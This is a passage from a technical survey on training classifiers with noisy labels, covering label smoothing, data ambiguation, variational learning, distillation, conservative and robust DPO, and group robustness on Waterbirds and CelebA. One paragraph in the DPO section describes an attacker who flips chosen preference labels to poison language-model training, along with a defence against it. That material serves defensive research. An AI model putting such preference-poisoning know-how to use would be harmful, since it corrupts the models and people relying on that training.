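
hard-label loss + λ ln(1 − p · t).

The added term falls as the current prediction agrees more with the stored one. Suppose the network has confidently called the mislabelled photograph a cat, so that t is close to 1 for "cat". Then p · t is about p_cat. If "cat" and "dog" share nearly all the probability, 1 − p_cat is about p_dog, and the loss becomes

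−ln p_dog + λ ln p_dog = (λ − 1) ln p_dog.

When λ is above 1, training lowers the loss by reducing the probability of the wrong label, whereas training with hard labels increases it. The added term also keeps the gradient from vanishing on correctly labelled examples once the network has learned them. On CIFAR-100 with ρ = 0.4, a ResNet-34 reached 68.28% accuracy with this method and 48.20% with hard labels.

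### A set of acceptable targets

Lienen and Hüllermeier (2023), in *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation*, build on label relaxation, their earlier alternative to label smoothing. In label relaxation, the loss is zero for any prediction that gives the labelled class a probability of at least 1 − α. Otherwise, the target gives 1 − α to the labelled class and divides α among the other classes in proportion to their predicted probabilities. The network can therefore predict that some wrong classes are more likely than others, whereas smoothing pushes them all towards the same probability.

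Data ambiguation adds to the acceptable classes any class whose predicted probability reaches a threshold β. The loss is zero once the acceptable classes together receive a probability of at least 1 − α. For the same photograph, with β = 0.5 and α = 0.1, "cat" joins "dog" as an acceptable class. Their combined probability is 0.68, below the required 0.9, so the loss is still positive. The target divides 0.9 between them in proportion to their predicted probabilities, giving 0.85 to "cat" and 0.05 to "dog". Once the network gives "cat" 0.9, the wrong label has no further effect. Lienen and Hüllermeier lower β during training, as the predictions become more reliable.

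They compared these methods using one training procedure with a ResNet-34 and symmetric noise, averaging over five runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 25% noise | CIFAR-10, 50% | CIFAR-10, 75% | CIFAR-100, 50% | CIFAR-100, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 79.05% | 55.03% | 30.03% | 37.16% | 13.66% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.1 | 76.66% | 53.95% | 29.03% | 37.61% | 13.53% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.25 | 77.48% | 53.08% | 28.29% | 39.80% | 14.18% |
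| Relaxation, α = 0.25 | 80.43% | 60.18% | 31.36% | 37.15% | 13.41% |
| Data ambiguation | 91.48% | 86.47% | 48.11% | 59.83% | 26.75% |
| Early-learning regularization | 92.45% | 88.39% | 72.58% | 48.72% | 38.35% |

Data ambiguation and early-learning regularization are more than 30 points ahead of smoothing on CIFAR-10 at 50% noise. Early-learning regularization on CIFAR-100 at 50% noise is the exception to the usual order, but its results varied by 27 points between runs, so some runs probably failed.

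In these experiments, smoothing alone lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas Lukasik and colleagues found gains of at least three points. The networks here probably memorized far more of the labels. Training on hard labels at 50% noise gave 55% accuracy, compared with the 78% that Ko and colleagues list. Smoothing alone only limits a network's confidence in the labels it memorizes, so it helps little when the network memorizes most of them.

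### Uncertainty about the weights

In their 2025 paper, Yang and colleagues obtain example-specific targets without designing a rule for them. Variational learning trains a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single value for each. At every step, the method draws weights at random around their current averages and computes the gradient there. For a two-class linear classifier with label y (0 or 1) and average logit f, the expected gradient on the logit is E[σ(f + noise)] − y, where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns a logit into a probability. Training with the average weights alone would give σ(f) − y. The random draws therefore have the same effect as replacing the label y with

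y + σ(f) − E[σ(f + noise)].

If the logit is 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3, σ(f) is 0.88 but its average over the noise is 0.72, so the label rises by 0.16. A label of 0, which contradicts the prediction, softens to 0.16, while a label of 1, which agrees with it, becomes 1.16, as with a negative smoothing rate. "Adaptive smoothing" therefore describes only part of the effect. The change is close to zero when the logit is far from zero or the weights have little uncertainty, so it mostly affects ambiguous and unusual images.

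Yang and colleagues compared IVON, an efficient version of variational learning, with label smoothing at the best of several rates. With 20% of CIFAR-100 labels moved to the next class in the list, IVON beat label smoothing by 9.1%. It also beat SAM, a method that trains weights to withstand small harmful changes, by 13.3%.

In another CIFAR-10 test, the share of wrong labels rose by five percentage points from each class to the next. In the two noisiest settings, smoothing and SAM stayed near 10% accuracy, the level of guessing, while IVON still learned. These settings are extreme, since the last class in the noisiest one never has the right label. Random weights change the features as well as the effective labels, so IVON's gains do not measure the value of adaptive smoothing alone.

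### Real labelling errors

The results so far come from errors that researchers added at random. Li and Zhu (2024), in *Noisy Label Processing for Classification*, describe datasets with real errors, such as Clothing1M. An estimated 38.5% of its labels are wrong because they were taken from keywords in the text around each photograph on shopping sites, rather than assigned by annotators looking at the pictures.

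Lienen and Hüllermeier ran the same methods on the annotators' labels in CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N.

| Method | CIFAR-10N, combined | CIFAR-10N, worst | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 88.74% | 64.93% | 52.88% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.1 | 88.63% | 63.10% | 53.48% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.25 | 87.03% | 66.14% | 53.98% |
| Data ambiguation | 91.71% | 82.91% | 59.22% |

Early-learning regularization did slightly better than data ambiguation on both sets of CIFAR-10N labels, reaching 92.68% and 84.82%. Plain smoothing gave no reliable gain on CIFAR-10N, since its apparent improvement on the worst labels is much smaller than the spread between runs. Differences in training therefore probably explain part of the larger gains Wei and colleagues reported there, though they also tried much higher smoothing rates.

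The differences are smaller on Clothing1M. Early-learning regularization reached 72.87% and the method of Ko and colleagues 73.78%, compared with about 69% for hard labels. An extended version of early-learning regularization with two networks reached 74.81%, and adding the auxiliary classifiers raised that to 74.92%. Wei and colleagues reported 73.44% with the best positive smoothing rate, so plain smoothing may be competitive with simpler methods on this dataset. These figures come from different training recipes. Yang and colleagues compared IVON, SAM and smoothing directly, and found that IVON beat smoothing and did about as well as SAM.

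### Distillation from noisy labels

A teacher network can also supply the softened target. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Distillation* (2017) trains a teacher on a small set of clean labels, then trains the student on

λ × given label + (1 − λ) × teacher's output.

The label and the teacher's output are both sometimes wrong, but if their errors are independent, a mixture of the two can be closer to the truth than either. Label smoothing instead mixes the label with the uniform distribution, which contains no information about the image. The table shows the difference for ten classes and ρ = 0.4, where 36% of labels are wrong. It gives the average squared distance between the target and the one-hot label of the true class, assuming the teacher puts full confidence in one class.

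| Target | Average squared distance |
|---|---|
| Given label | 0.72 |
| Smoothed label at the best rate, α = 0.4 | 0.58 |
| Teacher alone, correct on 70% of images | 0.60 |
| Best mixture of label and that teacher | 0.39 |
| Any mixture with a teacher that memorized the labels | 0.72 |

The last row shows that a teacher trained on the same noisy labels repeats the errors it memorizes. Lukasik and colleagues measured memorization and found that smoothing the teacher's training labels reduces it, which gives the student better targets on mislabeled images. This benefit can outweigh the loss of information about class similarity that Müller and colleagues blamed for worse students on clean data.

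### Preferences between two answers

Smoothing also applies to the preference labels used to train language models. A person compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model to favour the marked answer. For each answer, take the log of its probability under the model minus the log of its probability under a fixed reference model, and let h be this quantity for the preferred answer minus the same quantity for the rejected one. With a constant β, the DPO loss is

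−ln σ(βh).

This is the hard-label loss for two classes, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A", with a logit gap of βh. The conservative variant of DPO assumes that a share ε of the preferences is the wrong way round and uses

−(1 − ε) ln σ(βh) − ε ln σ(−βh),

which is label smoothing at α = 2ε. At ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest when βh is 2.2, so the model stops widening the gap there.

*Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) derives this loss by assuming that each preference flips with probability ε. The probability of the observed preference is then (1 − ε)σ(βh) + εσ(−βh), and its negative logarithm is the forward-corrected loss for two classes. Because the logarithm is concave, the conservative loss is an upper bound on the corrected loss, and the paper replaces the corrected loss with this bound. This replacement changes which models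 the loss favours. As the gap grows at ε = 0.1, the corrected loss levels off at 0.11, while the conservative loss grows without limit.

Robust DPO instead subtracts the flipped term:

[(1 − ε) × (loss on the given order) − ε × (loss on the reversed order)] / (1 − 2ε).

This is backward correction, which at ε = 0.1 is equivalent to label smoothing with a rate of −0.25. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that values of ε from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most annotation noise. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) calls the conservative loss, which has a plus sign, robust DPO, so anyone comparing results should check the sign.

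The derivation does not show which loss gives a better model when preferences are wrong, and both losses assume that preferences are flipped at random. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study an attacker who chooses which preferences to flip in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. In a simplified model where h is linear in the weights, each flip shifts the gradient by an amount that does not depend on the current weights. Pairs whose answers differ more in their features cause larger shifts, so an attacker would target them. Their defence, which they tested on three public preference datasets, removes the K most influential pairs or reduces their weight. Smoothing reduces the influence of every pair in the same proportion, so it does not single out the pairs an attacker would choose. *PLC-DPO* (2026) raises the related problem that in some pairs neither answer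 is better. The right target for such a pair is one half, whatever the flip rate elsewhere.

### Wrong labels and spurious features together

Real datasets can have wrong labels and spurious features at the same time, and the usual remedies conflict. *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains one network, then trains a second with extra weight on the training examples the first one misclassifies. Many of these examples break the spurious pattern, such as a water bird on land, so the second network relies less on the background. But the first network's errors also include mislabelled examples, such as a water bird on water labelled as a land bird, so the second network gives extra weight to wrong labels too.

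On Waterbirds, about 5% of the training images break the usual pairing of bird and background. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a first network that predicts the true class of every mislabelled image would collect twice as many wrong labels as useful exceptions. In *Improving Group Robustness under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured the damage by flipping labels at random. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

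| Noise | Waterbirds, hard labels | Waterbirds, train twice | Waterbirds, entropy method | CelebA, hard labels | CelebA, train twice | CelebA, entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 84.6% | 82.8% | 48.7% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| 10% | 64.8% | 56.5% | 84.2% | 47.7% | 74.8% | 79.7% |
| 20% | 64.9% | 6.0% | 83.2% | 48.0% | 24.5% | 81.1% |
| 30% | 62.9% | 2.7% | 81.8% | 48.5% | 15.1% | 77.8% |

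With 20% of the labels wrong, the average accuracy of training twice on Waterbirds fell to 13.5%, which is worse than guessing. Giving the mislabeled examples more than four times the normal weight makes the wrong labels outweigh the right ones, so the second network learns to swap the classes.

The entropy method, from Oh and colleagues, selects the examples on which the first network is uncertain, instead of those it gets wrong. A mislabelled water bird on water still gets a confident prediction, because the bird and the background both suggest the same class. When a water bird is on land, they suggest different classes, so the prediction is uncertain whatever the label. This works only if the first network has not memorized the labels and is not overconfident. Oh and colleagues therefore train it with a loss that tolerates wrong labels, add the confidence penalty of Pereyra and colleagues,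 and average its predictions over many sampled sets of weights. The second network trains on hard labels, with extra copies of the uncertain examples.

Nobody seems to have tested label smoothing on this joint problem, and Oh and colleagues leave it out of their main comparison. They combine the confidence penalty, a closely related method, with a different loss, so their result is only weak evidence about label smoothing with cross-entropy.

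The adaptive methods in this section could make the opposite mistake from training twice. Suppose a network relies on the background and confidently classifies a land bird on water as a water bird, although its label is correct. Ko and colleagues' rule would smooth that label almost completely, data ambiguation would accept "water bird" as an answer, and early-learning regularization would hold the network to its first prediction. Each method would discount the examples that could correct the reliance on background. Testing the methods on the noisy Waterbirds and CelebA tasks would show how serious this problem is.

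*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) introduces a harder test, in which up to 60% of the labels in the minority groups are wrong and the other groups keep their original labels. With two classes and 60% of a group's labels wrong, the average target for the true class in that group is 0.4. Smoothing at any positive rate below 1 raises this average but keeps it below 0.5, so the wrong class still has the higher average target.
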